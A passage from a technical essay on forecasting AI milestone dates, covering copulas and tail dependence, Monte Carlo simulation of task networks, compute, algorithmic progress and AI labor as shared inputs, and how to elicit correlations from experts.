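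Even a correct correlation doesn't determine how often extreme delays coincide. An exceedance probability measures this, such as the chance that B is above its 99th percentile given that A is above its own. *Non-linear dependences in finance*, a 2013 work on market risk, explains that normal variables can be strongly correlated overall and still be nearly independent in the extremes. Under a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, the exceedance probability falls to zero as the percentile approaches 100%.

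A t copula keeps the extremes joined. To draw from it, we take the correlated normals and multiply all of them by √(ν/S), where S is a single draw from a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom. We then convert to percentiles with the t distribution instead of Φ. A small S pushes every task in that run toward its extremes at once, and this happens more often when ν is small. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the limiting exceedance probability as

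2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where ρ is the correlation parameter and T is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. The table compares the two copulas for ρ = 0.6 and ν = 3.

| A is above its | Chance that B is too, if independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5% | 31% | 43% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 19% | 39% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 9% | 38% |
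| Limit | 0% | 0% | 37% |

Dependence in the tail declines slowly under the Gaussian copula. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* cautions that a limit of zero does not imply independence in the tail, and *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018) likewise finds that dependence remains at finite levels. The choice between the two copulas will usually matter little for a forecast's 80% range, but it matters for questions about disasters.

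Suppose A and B are alternative routes to a milestone and both need a lot of compute. A severe compute shortage, perhaps after a war stops production at the main chip factories, could delay both. Each route has a 1% chance of taking longer than 11.4 years. The chance that both take longer than that is 0.01% if their durations are independent, 0.19% under the Gaussian copula and 0.39% under the t copula.

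If the milestone requires both A and B, the effect reverses. The chance that at least one is unfinished after 11.4 years falls from 1.81% under the Gaussian copula to 1.61% under the t copula, because more of the extreme delays in A and B fall in the same runs.

The t copula also models a shortage imperfectly. It links extreme speed as tightly as extreme delay, although a glut of chips may not speed up everything. Putting a whole network under one t copula also links the extremes of tasks that have nothing in common, because with ν = 3 the limiting exceedance probability is still 12% when the correlation ρ is 0.

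A risk driver can represent the shortage directly. Suppose A and B have independent lognormal durations, except for a 5% chance that a shortage doubles both. Their overall correlation is only about 0.2. But if A takes more than 11.4 years, there is a 19% chance that B does too, because a shortage is the most likely explanation. A Gaussian copula with the same overall correlation would make that chance about 7%. If a forecaster can name the disaster, a risk driver is probably the better method, since the disaster's probability and severity are easier to argue about than degrees of freedom.

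Insurers also have to choose a copula when they combine the risks of several lines of business. *Economic Capital and the Aggregation of Risks Using Copulas* found that the capital a company needs varies widely with the copula.

### Events, routes and changing rates

Some tasks may never finish. If B has a 10% chance of failing permanently and C requires B, one run in ten has no finish date, and the simulation records "never" for it. The mean date is then undefined, but we can still calculate the median and the chance of finishing by any given year. Averaging only the successful runs gives the expected date if the milestone happens, which is too early as a forecast that also allows for failure.

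Changing one line of the program lets it model alternative routes, by using the earliest finish instead of the latest. Barbosa and colleagues add decision points, where a run follows one of several branches with given probabilities, and loops, where a group of tasks such as testing and correction repeats a random number of times. Their algorithm draws durations independently, but a forecaster could use correlated draws instead.

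A simulation can also mix ordinary outcomes with rare bad ones. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies copulas and Monte Carlo simulation to business workflows that use AI. In one example, where robots pick goods in a warehouse, the model usually draws the picking time from a distribution taken from older machines, but with a small probability it draws from one with a much longer tail. A milestone forecast could model the failure of a research approach in the same way, although the small probability would be largely a guess.

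Changing rates of work are hard to handle with formulas because a task's duration may depend on when it starts. Suppose a task needs 10 units of work. Researchers complete 1 unit per year today, and this rate grows continuously at 20% a year. The task takes 5.5 years if it starts now but 3.7 years if it starts three years from now. If growth stops after year 3, the task takes 6.2 years if it starts now. A simulation can step through the calendar and add up the work done until the task is complete. A delay early in the network then automatically changes how long later tasks take.

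### Which task sets the date

Each run has a definite critical path, so the program can count how often each task is on it. Nduka and van Dorp, in *Monitoring Uncertainty in Project Completion Times*, call the probability that a task is on a critical path its criticality index. The fraction of runs in which the task is on the critical path estimates this index without multiplying probabilities, which the chip designers had to treat as an approximation.

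Correlation changes the index. If B's expected time in the example with normal durations were 6 years instead of 5, B would finish after A in 64% of runs under independence and in 71% at a correlation of 0.6. The task with the longer expected time finishes later more often when shared conditions move both tasks together.

A forecaster can find how much time a faster task would save by running the simulation again with the shorter task. The index does not measure this. With the original durations and a correlation of 0.6, A and B are each critical in half the runs, but making A a year shorter brings the expected finish forward by only 0.39 years, because B then holds up C more often.

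The index also covers only tasks, but the largest source of uncertainty may be a driver. For a driver, one can calculate the correlation between its value and the finish date across runs. In the common-factor version of the example, this correlation is 0.89, although neither A nor B has an index above 50%.

### Experiments on shipbuilding schedules

Van Dorp and Duffey measured the effect of dependence on an 18-task shipbuilding schedule. Each task's duration had a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. If every task took its most likely duration, the project would take 144 days. The only driver was engineering change orders, which are design changes made after work has begun. Van Dorp and Duffey assumed that the extent of these changes explained 50% of the uncertainty in some tasks' durations and 75% in others.

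Dependence between tasks hardly changed the mean completion time, but it raised the time by which completion was 95% likely from 151.2 to 159.3 days, roughly doubling the margin above 144 days. The assumed dependence was very strong, though. Under the paper's formula, a driver that explains 50% or 75% of the uncertainty has a rank correlation of 0.85 or 0.97, and the paper acknowledges that a reader might find the effect exaggerated.

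In a second test, they used a 250-task schedule of the kind shipyards prepare before signing a contract, with several groups of related tasks. The 95% date moved from 383.7 to 420.8 days, an increase of 9.7%, compared with 5.4% in the small network. They expect the effect to grow with network size even when dependence is weaker, which is consistent with the arithmetic of long sequences, but they caution against generalizing.

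van Dorp repeated the 18-task experiment with less dependence, new duration estimates and two drivers, change orders and the availability of cranes. Knowing the drivers narrowed each task's range by an average of 25%. The standard deviation of the completion time rose from 5.04 days to 8.74, while the mean went from 155.15 to 154.92. Replacing the triangular distributions with PERT's beta distributions, and keeping the tasks independent, lowered the mean by about five days. For these ships, the shape of the distributions affected the expected date much more than dependence did, and dependence had the larger effect on the range.

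The 25% may be too low. When naval architects estimated the influence of five drivers on a schedule of 254 tasks, their answers implied reductions of around 75%. Nduka and van Dorp linked the same 18 tasks through a single common factor, with an average correlation of about 0.5, and also found that dependence widened the range at the start of the project.

These experiments show how sensitive a schedule is to the assumption of independence, but not how much dependence to assume, because none of them compares simulated completion dates with those of real ships. The ship tasks also vary by only a few days around durations of up to several weeks, which leaves little merge bias for correlation to remove. AI tasks are far more uncertain relative to their length, so correlation should shift the expected date more, as it does in the A, B, C example.

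### Cost and accuracy compared with formulas

The time a run takes is roughly proportional to the number of arrows in the network, if loops do not repeat many times. For a few dozen milestones, 10,000 runs take a few million simple operations, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds or less.

Simulation takes little compute, whereas an exact solution can be infeasible even when durations are independent. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the expected finish date is NP-hard for plans that mix sequences with parallel tasks, although it is easy for discrete durations when the plan contains only sequences or only parallel tasks. Simulation avoids this difficulty by accepting a small chance of a large error. Its standard error depends on the number of runs and the probability being estimated, not on the number of tasks. For independent durations, Cohen and colleagues' approximation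 was more accurate and faster than simple sampling in their tests.

Moment propagation has no sampling error, but when A and B were lognormal with a correlation of 0.6, it misestimated the expected merge date by 0.04 years and the standard deviation of that date by 0.25 years. A simulation of 10,000 runs estimates both with a standard error of about 0.02 years.

The formulas are still useful for checking a simulation program. With normal durations and a correlation of 0.6 among all three tasks, the expected finish of C is 7.71 years. A simulation of 10,000 runs should come within 0.05 years of that about 95% of the time, so a much larger gap probably means the code has a mistake.

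## Compute, data and algorithmic progress as shared inputs

The correlation of 0.6 in the A, B, C example was an assumption. For AI milestones, a forecaster can try to derive the correlation from the inputs the tasks share.

### One shared rate of progress

In the simplest case, every task proceeds at the same rate, and tasks differ only in how much work they need:

duration = work / rate

log duration = log work − log rate

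Suppose the work for A, the work for B and the rate are independent of one another. The two log durations then have only the log rate in common, so their covariance equals its variance. If both amounts of work are equally uncertain,

correlation of log durations = variance of log rate / (variance of log rate + variance of log work)

With standard deviations of 0.5 for the log rate and 0.7 for the log work, the correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.49) = 0.34. One standard deviation above the median is 1.65 times the median for the rate and twice the median for the work. A correlation of 0.6 would require the rate to be more uncertain than the work.

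Milestones with well-understood requirements are more strongly correlated, because a larger share of their uncertainty comes from the inputs they have in common. If the standard deviation of the log rate stays at 0.5, two milestones have a correlation of 0.74 when the standard deviation of their log work is 0.3, and 0.15 when it is 1.2. The correlation is 0.33 if one milestone has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the other 1.2.

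The correlation that a shared input creates between milestones depends on how uncertain its growth rate is. If everyone knew that compute would quadruple every year, it would create no correlation between the milestones, even if they all depended on it heavily. A perfectly steady but poorly measured rate does create correlation, because a forecaster who overestimates it will predict every milestone too early.

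The formula also assumes that one rate applies to both tasks throughout. If A runs in this decade and B in the next, the rates may differ. If the two log rates are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation of the log durations halves, to 0.17.

### Several inputs with different weights

With several inputs, each milestone has a weight for each one:

log duration = log work − a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ − …

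Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the logarithms of the rates at which the inputs become available, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the milestone's weights. This is the chip designers' common-factor form on a logarithmic scale, except that each input has its own variance. In the covariance, the product of the two weights is multiplied by that variance.

Suppose an AI system that can run a software project depends on compute and algorithms, with a weight of 0.5 on each, while a household robot depends on compute and recordings of robots at work, also with weights of 0.5. Each log input has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each log amount of work has a standard deviation of 0.3. If all of these vary independently, the two milestones share only compute, and their log durations have a correlation of 0.29. If algorithmic progress were instead perfectly correlated with compute, the correlation would rise to 0.46,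 even though the robot does not depend on algorithms. A forecast therefore needs to account for correlations between inputs as well as which inputs each milestone depends on.

Weights seem to differ between kinds of task. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability. It found one in three of them, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found no such acceleration in the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, had not focused on these conditions.

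Epoch AI also notes that the weights are hard to estimate because companies increased reinforcement learning, the compute used to answer questions, and the length of the models' reasoning within the same few months. When inputs rise together, their joint effect is much easier to estimate from past data than the effect of each.

### When algorithmic progress follows compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, so its logarithmic growth rate is the sum of the rates for compute and efficiency. Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3.5, roughly in line with recent estimates, the milestone is 5.2 years away. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, compute roughly doubles each year. The milestone is then 7.1 years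 away if efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, and 10.4 years away if the growth rate of efficiency halves too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the second case. They forecast the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Their model has two equations:

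Y = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from growth economics. In it, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as efficiency improves.

Differentiating the first equation gives

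growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments expand faster than ideas get harder, this ratio rises and A speeds up; if they expand more slowly, A slows down. The growth rate of A therefore settles where the top and bottom of the ratio grow equally fast:

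growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

According to Whitfill and colleagues, compute has grown so quickly that half of any gap closes within months. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute, the equations combine into

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute grew at a steady rate. The ratio of the two growth rates, s, must therefore have been constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and each doubling takes about 14 months.

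The shared-rate formula applies here too. The work is the logarithm of the factor by which the time horizon has to grow, and the rate is proportional to compute growth. With standard deviations of 0.5 for the log growth rate and 0.7 for log work, the correlation is again 0.34. If algorithms improved independently of compute, compute would supply only about 53% of the growth in effective compute in the example above, and uncertainty about compute alone would produce a correlation of about 0.13.

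Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so if s is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. They inferred most time horizons from benchmark scores and also measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than usual. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across all 30 data points. This supports the model, but two families are a small sample, and a constant s is compatible with other theories of where algorithmic progress comes from.

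In OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterward. Using this projection moves the forecast arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years for month-long tasks at 80% reliability and two years for week-long tasks at 50%. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after compute growth slows.

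The delays also depend on s staying constant. The data fit slightly better if s declines as compute grows, and in that version the delay for week-long tasks at 50% rises from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. For a milestone network, it may be most useful for showing that using one correlation for every pair is too crude, because a slowdown that starts in 2028 makes the milestones after that date much more strongly correlated with one another than with earlier ones.

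### Research labor

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their equation for algorithmic progress. They assume that experimental compute is the constraint, so more labor, human or AI, would not speed up progress. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software at an increasing pace without needing more chips. In an appendix, they let both compute and human staff contribute. If staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, as at OpenAI, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% when staff is left out.

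Adding human staff therefore changes little. AI labor could change much more, because a company can add it faster than it can hire people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

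If progress were proportional to compute growth, doubling the pace of progress would have required doubling the growth rate of compute. METR's finding is therefore strong evidence against leaving labor out, but it is not conclusive, because the proportional rule uses all research compute, including experiments, while METR's statement is about training compute. METR also measured progress with an index of benchmark scores instead of the time horizon. A reasonable reading is that the rule describes 2019 to 2025 well, but that forecasts from 2026 onward need a term for AI labor.

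### Algorithmic gains that need scale

Compute can also affect algorithmic progress in a second way, because some improvements save more compute when developers use more of it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small model and found that most had reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance by less than a factor of 2. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and adding estimates from other research still left the total below 100.

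Experiments at different scales accounted for most of the missing gain. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at reaching an easy level of performance, but 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, all the changes together give a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this comes from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. With about a millionth of the compute, the total gain may be only 20-fold.

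Over that period, much of what looked like algorithmic progress may have been growth in compute. Here, compute increases the value of existing algorithms, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model, researchers use compute to run the experiments that lead to new ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may overlook an improvement if it looks modest in small tests, so limits on compute could also slow discovery.

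The main weakness is that they extrapolate from a largest model of 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than in the models they draw conclusions about. Their results also depend on how well they tuned the older design, and don't cover reinforcement learning or anything else introduced after 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers the same question but, for lack of data, assumes that algorithmic gains do not depend on scale.

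Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ too. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives 2.1 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 4 or 5 times depending on which Llama family it uses for calibration, with 95% intervals of 1 to 10 and 2 to 10. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5 times, with an interval from about 2 to 37, but their estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, so the figures don't all measure the same thing. If a forecaster uses one of these numbers for every milestone, any error in it will affect every date, so a simulation should draw the number once per run and use it for all the milestones.

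### Whether data is a separate limit

Whitfill and colleagues' equations have no term for data, so better data can only appear as algorithmic progress. This works as long as the supply of data keeps pace with the other inputs, which was not the case for Llama 3.1, one of the model families in their test. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data relative to their size, and their time horizons leveled off. Whitfill and colleagues then replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same training performance if data and model size were in balance. With this adjustment, a single slope explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%, which suggests that extra compute raised time horizons less when the amount of data stayed fixed.

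Data quality also matters, but estimates of its effect vary. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency, while a new one gave a 10-fold gain. Better data is one possible reason their reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of limits in data, compute or algorithms that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment.

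None of this measures how much a lack of data delays a particular milestone. For milestones that rely on text and code, forecasters can probably treat data as part of algorithmic progress. But someone has to record much of the data a household robot needs. Uncertainty about that data affects only the robot milestone, or a group of robotics milestones, so including it lowers the robot's correlation with software milestones.

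### Substitutes and bottlenecks

Weights are constant only if inputs can replace one another. In the version with staff, Whitfill and colleagues multiply powers of the two inputs, a form economists call Cobb–Douglas:

research input = E^(1−α) × L^α

L is labor, and α is set to about 0.67. A 10% loss of compute then has the same proportional effect however much labor there is, and enough extra labor can offset it. Correlations from such inputs do not change as the inputs grow.

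At the other extreme, the scarcest input sets the pace, and more of the others doesn't help. Suppose the household robot and an AI surgeon each need compute and their own special data, and each advances at the lower of the rates that these two inputs allow. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 0.5 for the log of that lower rate and 0.7 for log work. If compute is certain to be the scarcer input for both, their log durations have a correlation of 0.34. If data is certain to be scarcer for both, the correlation is zero, because the two kinds of data are unrelated. If these two cases are equally likely and the rates are otherwise alike, the correlation is 0.17.

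During a chip shortage, compute becomes the limiting input for many tasks that had been limited by other inputs, so their delays become more correlated. A correlation estimated while chips are plentiful will therefore be too low for a shortage. This is a reason to expect extreme delays to coincide more often than a Gaussian copula implies.

Economists use one formula for the cases in between:

output = (½E^r + ½L^r)^(1/r)

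As the substitution parameter r approaches 0, a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function becomes Cobb–Douglas, and as r becomes very negative, output depends only on the scarcer input. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a median r of −0.15 between labor and compute and about −2 between different coding tasks.

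If AI multiplies research labor by ten while compute stays the same, compute's weight stays at its initial 0.5 under Cobb–Douglas, but rises to 0.59 if r is −0.15 and to 0.99 if r is −2. If two companies have separate research teams but buy chips in the same market, and labor and compute are equally uncertain, the correlation between the companies' log rates of progress is then 0.5 under Cobb–Douglas, 0.67 if r is −0.15 and nearly 1 if r is −2. AI milestones may therefore become more correlated over time if automation makes labor abundant, even if the chip market does not become less predictable.

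### Counting a shared cause twice

A simulation that draws the rate of progress once per run already produces a correlation between milestones. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the log rate and 0.7 for the log work of each milestone, the log durations of A and B have a correlation of 0.34. An expert who also estimates a correlation of 0.34 is probably thinking of the same cause. If the forecaster then gives the two amounts of log work a correlation of 0.34 as well, the correlation between the log durations rises to 0.56.

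The remedy is to run the simulation first, compare the correlation it produces with the expert's estimate, and add only enough to make up the difference. If the expert's estimate is 0.5, the log amounts of work need a correlation of 0.24, which might represent an obstacle that could delay both milestones. If the simulated correlation already exceeds the expert's estimate, either the simulation assumes too much uncertainty in the shared inputs or the expert has overlooked one of them.

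Arrows in the network also create correlation. Suppose C has to wait only for A, and their durations are independent, with standard deviations of 2 years for A and 1 year for C. Their finish dates still have a correlation of 0.89, because any delay in A also delays C. An expert might well give this number when asked how strongly the two milestones move together. Using it as the correlation between the durations would raise the standard deviation of C's finish date from 2.2 years to 2.9. Experts therefore need to know whether they are being asked about dates or durations.

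A third form of double counting affects the average date as well as the range. Companies made their past algorithmic progress while compute was growing, and part of the measured trend may result from that growth. In the example with a million-fold gain in effective compute, a forecaster could get efficiency growth of 3.5 times a year either by extending the past trend or by modelling it as an effect of compute growth. Including both would put the milestone 3.5 years away instead of 5.2. The causal link has to replace the trend, or at least the part it explains.

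### When AI speeds up its own research

The arrows of a dependency network cannot represent AI that helps with AI research, because such AI speeds up tasks already under way and does so before it reaches any milestone.

Suppose A is a coding milestone that doubles the speed of all further research, and B needs eight years of work at today's speed. If A arrives in year 3, B has five years of work left, which takes two and a half years, so B arrives in year 5.5. If A arrives in year 7, B arrives in year 7.5. A four-year delay in A therefore delays B by only two years, and the two dates are perfectly correlated even though neither task is a prerequisite for the other. A network with no link between them would put B in year 8 in both cases. An arrow making A a prerequisite for B would also be wrong, because it would stop B from starting until A was done.

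In reality the effect builds up gradually. Kwa's model describes it with two equations, one for the efficiency S of AI software and one for the share f of research tasks that AI can do:

rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

C now stands for compute in general. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share, f, rises beyond H. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labor and compute. The term L / (1 − f) appears because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 90%, it gets ten times as many. More research raises S, which raises f, which speeds up research again.

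Compute and diminishing returns weaken this loop. With an α of 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, doubling the labor on each task raises research output by only 15%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 58%. *My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar reduction by hand, estimating a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering work but only 1.15 or 1.2 times for AI progress. The second figure is lower because engineering is one part of research labor, labor is one input to algorithmic progress, and algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of overall progress.

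METR's assessment leaves the strength of the loop in doubt. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. The growth of benchmark scores is a better guide. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Unreleased models matter a great deal to the estimate because, as thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by the old pace.

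METR's overall range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. Treating this range as a 95% interval gives the log rate a standard deviation of about 0.21. With a standard deviation of 0.7 for log work, the correlation between two milestones is less than 0.1, so the feedback would hardly correlate the dates if the present speed were its only unknown.

How the speed will change next is more uncertain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives within a year. If compute or some other input becomes a bottleneck, the pace could stay near its current level or drop. METR had studied possible bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the log of the shared rate of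 progress had a standard deviation of 0.7, the same as the log of each task's work, the log durations of any two tasks would have a correlation of 0.5.

A simulation that steps through time can include the feedback loop between AI and research. At each step, it computes research speed from the current level of AI, then uses that speed to compute the level for the next step. This is not circular, because AI in one month affects research only in later months. The forecaster should draw the uncertain exponents once per run, so that a loop that starts strong stays strong throughout the run. Kwa draws most of the parameters independently and links the outcomes through the equations, which also avoids counting the feedback twice.

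### How much of an input delay reaches the milestone

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic's other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this will make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

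The six-week delay postpones the milestone by only 5 to 7% of that time, probably because the other inputs keep growing in the meantime, so researchers can use the extra weeks to improve the algorithms for the postponed run. In critical path method terms, most of the delay falls on work that had time to spare. But if all research compute stopped growing for six weeks, for training and experiments alike, the milestone would arrive a full six weeks later under Whitfill and colleagues' rule.

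A delay can also postpone later milestones by more than its own length. Amodei proposed a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and committed Anthropic to trying 14 days. If this rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. For a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, Lifland's estimates are about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The wait recurs with every new model and slows the feedback loop each time, so later milestones accumulate more delay.

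These estimates come from a model, and Lifland describes those for the 60-to-90-day period as highly uncertain. But they show why a forecaster should enter a delay as a change to the one input it affects, over the particular weeks it lasts, and then use the equations to calculate the new dates. Moving the dangerous-capabilities milestone back by six weeks would overstate the effect of Anthropic's delay by a factor of 14 to 21, if the AI Futures Project's median is right.

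## Asking experts how strongly quantities move together

The correlation between two milestones depends on how closely their inputs move together, which is hard to estimate from past data. Suppose a forecaster has seven yearly growth rates each for compute and algorithmic efficiency, and the two series have a correlation of 0.6. With so few years, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

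Correlating the levels of compute and efficiency instead of their growth rates would give a value close to 1, but the same is true of any two quantities that rise steadily. Compute and efficiency may have risen together because investors funded both, because the experiments that improve algorithms need compute, or by coincidence. A forecast for 2030 depends on which of these explanations will still hold. If chips run short while AI systems take over more of the research, compute could grow more slowly than expected in the same years that algorithms improve faster than expected.

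Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, regard experts as the only sensible source when relevant data are missing. They also see a role for experts when the data cover ordinary conditions but other causes may dominate in extreme ones, as a chip shortage might in AI.

### The exceedance question

Each expert first has to give a distribution for each quantity separately. Otherwise, each expert answers relative to their own unstated distribution, and nobody can compare the answers (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018, *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*).

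Suppose an expert's median for algorithmic efficiency in 2030 is 100 times today's level, with a 16% chance of more than 300 times. The expert has also given a median for compute in 2030. The forecaster then asks how likely efficiency is to exceed its median if compute exceeds its own. An expert who sees no connection between the two should answer 0.50, because efficiency has an even chance of exceeding its median whatever compute does. An answer of 0.70 would mean the expert thinks the two tend to be high together.

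Converting this to a correlation requires a copula, and the usual choice is the Gaussian. If Z and Y are independent standard normals, we can write the two quantities on the normal scale as

compute: Z

efficiency: rZ + √(1 − r²) × Y

and plot each possible future as a point with coordinates Z and Y. Every direction from the center of the plot is equally likely. Both quantities are above their medians when the direction lies in a wedge whose angle is 90° plus the angle whose sine is r. Dividing the wedge by 360° gives the chance that both are above. Compute is above its median half the time, so the expert's conditional probability P is twice that chance. In radians,

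P = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

r = sin(π × (P − 0.5))

An answer of 0.70 therefore gives r = sin(π × 0.20) = 0.59. The wedge is 126° wide, or 35% of the circle.

Small changes in the answer change r a lot. An answer of 0.65 gives an r of 0.45, and an answer of 0.75 gives 0.71. The forecast is less sensitive to the answer. If log compute and log efficiency are equally uncertain, a correlation of 0.59 makes the range for log effective compute 26% wider than it would be under independence. Answers of 0.65 and 0.75 make it 21% and 31% wider. A rough answer is therefore much better than assuming independence.

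The expert can also give the chance that compute and efficiency end up either both above or both below their medians. This chance always equals the conditional probability, because the two outcomes are equally likely when the thresholds are medians. The 2017 review by Werner and colleagues recommends wider use of this question.

Experts' answers about medians give little information about extremes. The same formula holds for the t copula, so an answer of 0.70 fits both it and the Gaussian copula, although the t copula makes joint extremes more likely. A forecaster who cares about joint extremes should therefore ask about high percentiles as well. According to the 2018 chapter by Werner and colleagues, Morales-Nápoles and others did this for rainfall in Rotterdam by asking how often a shower that lasts more than 4 hours also brings more than 6 millimeters of rain, where both figures are 95th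 percentiles.

When experts judge extremes, it may help to consider the causes one at a time. The 2017 review describes a method by Arbenz and Canestraro in which experts list what could make the first quantity extreme, estimate how likely each cause is given that the quantity is extreme, and judge how often that cause would make the second quantity extreme too. Suppose route A to a milestone is extremely late. An expert might give a 40% chance that the reason is a chip shortage, 30% that a research approach shared with route B has failed, and 30% that the problem is specific to A. If B is also extremely late in 50%, 30% and 1% of these cases, respectively, the exceedance probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 29%. The actuaries who tried the method found it easy.

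### Other forms of the question

The shortest question is "What is the correlation?" The forecaster should specify rank correlation, which only makes sense if one quantity consistently rises or consistently falls as the other rises. For example, a single number could not describe the relationship if moderate compute growth helped algorithmic progress but very fast growth distracted researchers from it.

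A verbal scale avoids numbers. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of asking, and the 2017 review describes their version of the scale. It has seven points, from 1 for a very strong negative relationship to 7 for a very strong positive one, with 4 for none. The conversion is

rank correlation = (point − 4) / 3

This assumes that the labels are evenly spaced and mean the same thing to everyone. It also allows only three positive values (0.33, 0.67 and 1), so an answer of "very strong" becomes a perfect correlation. It would probably be better to set the top value at about 0.9.

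A conditional median question gives the expert a value for compute and asks for a new median for efficiency, which lets experts answer in units they use. Suppose compute is at its 84th percentile, which is one standard deviation above the median on the normal scale. Under a Gaussian copula with correlation r, the new median for efficiency is r standard deviations above the old one on that scale. A correlation of 0.59 puts it at the 72nd percentile. If efficiency has a lognormal distribution, that is about 190 times today's level instead of 100 times.

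Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, use a slightly different rule:

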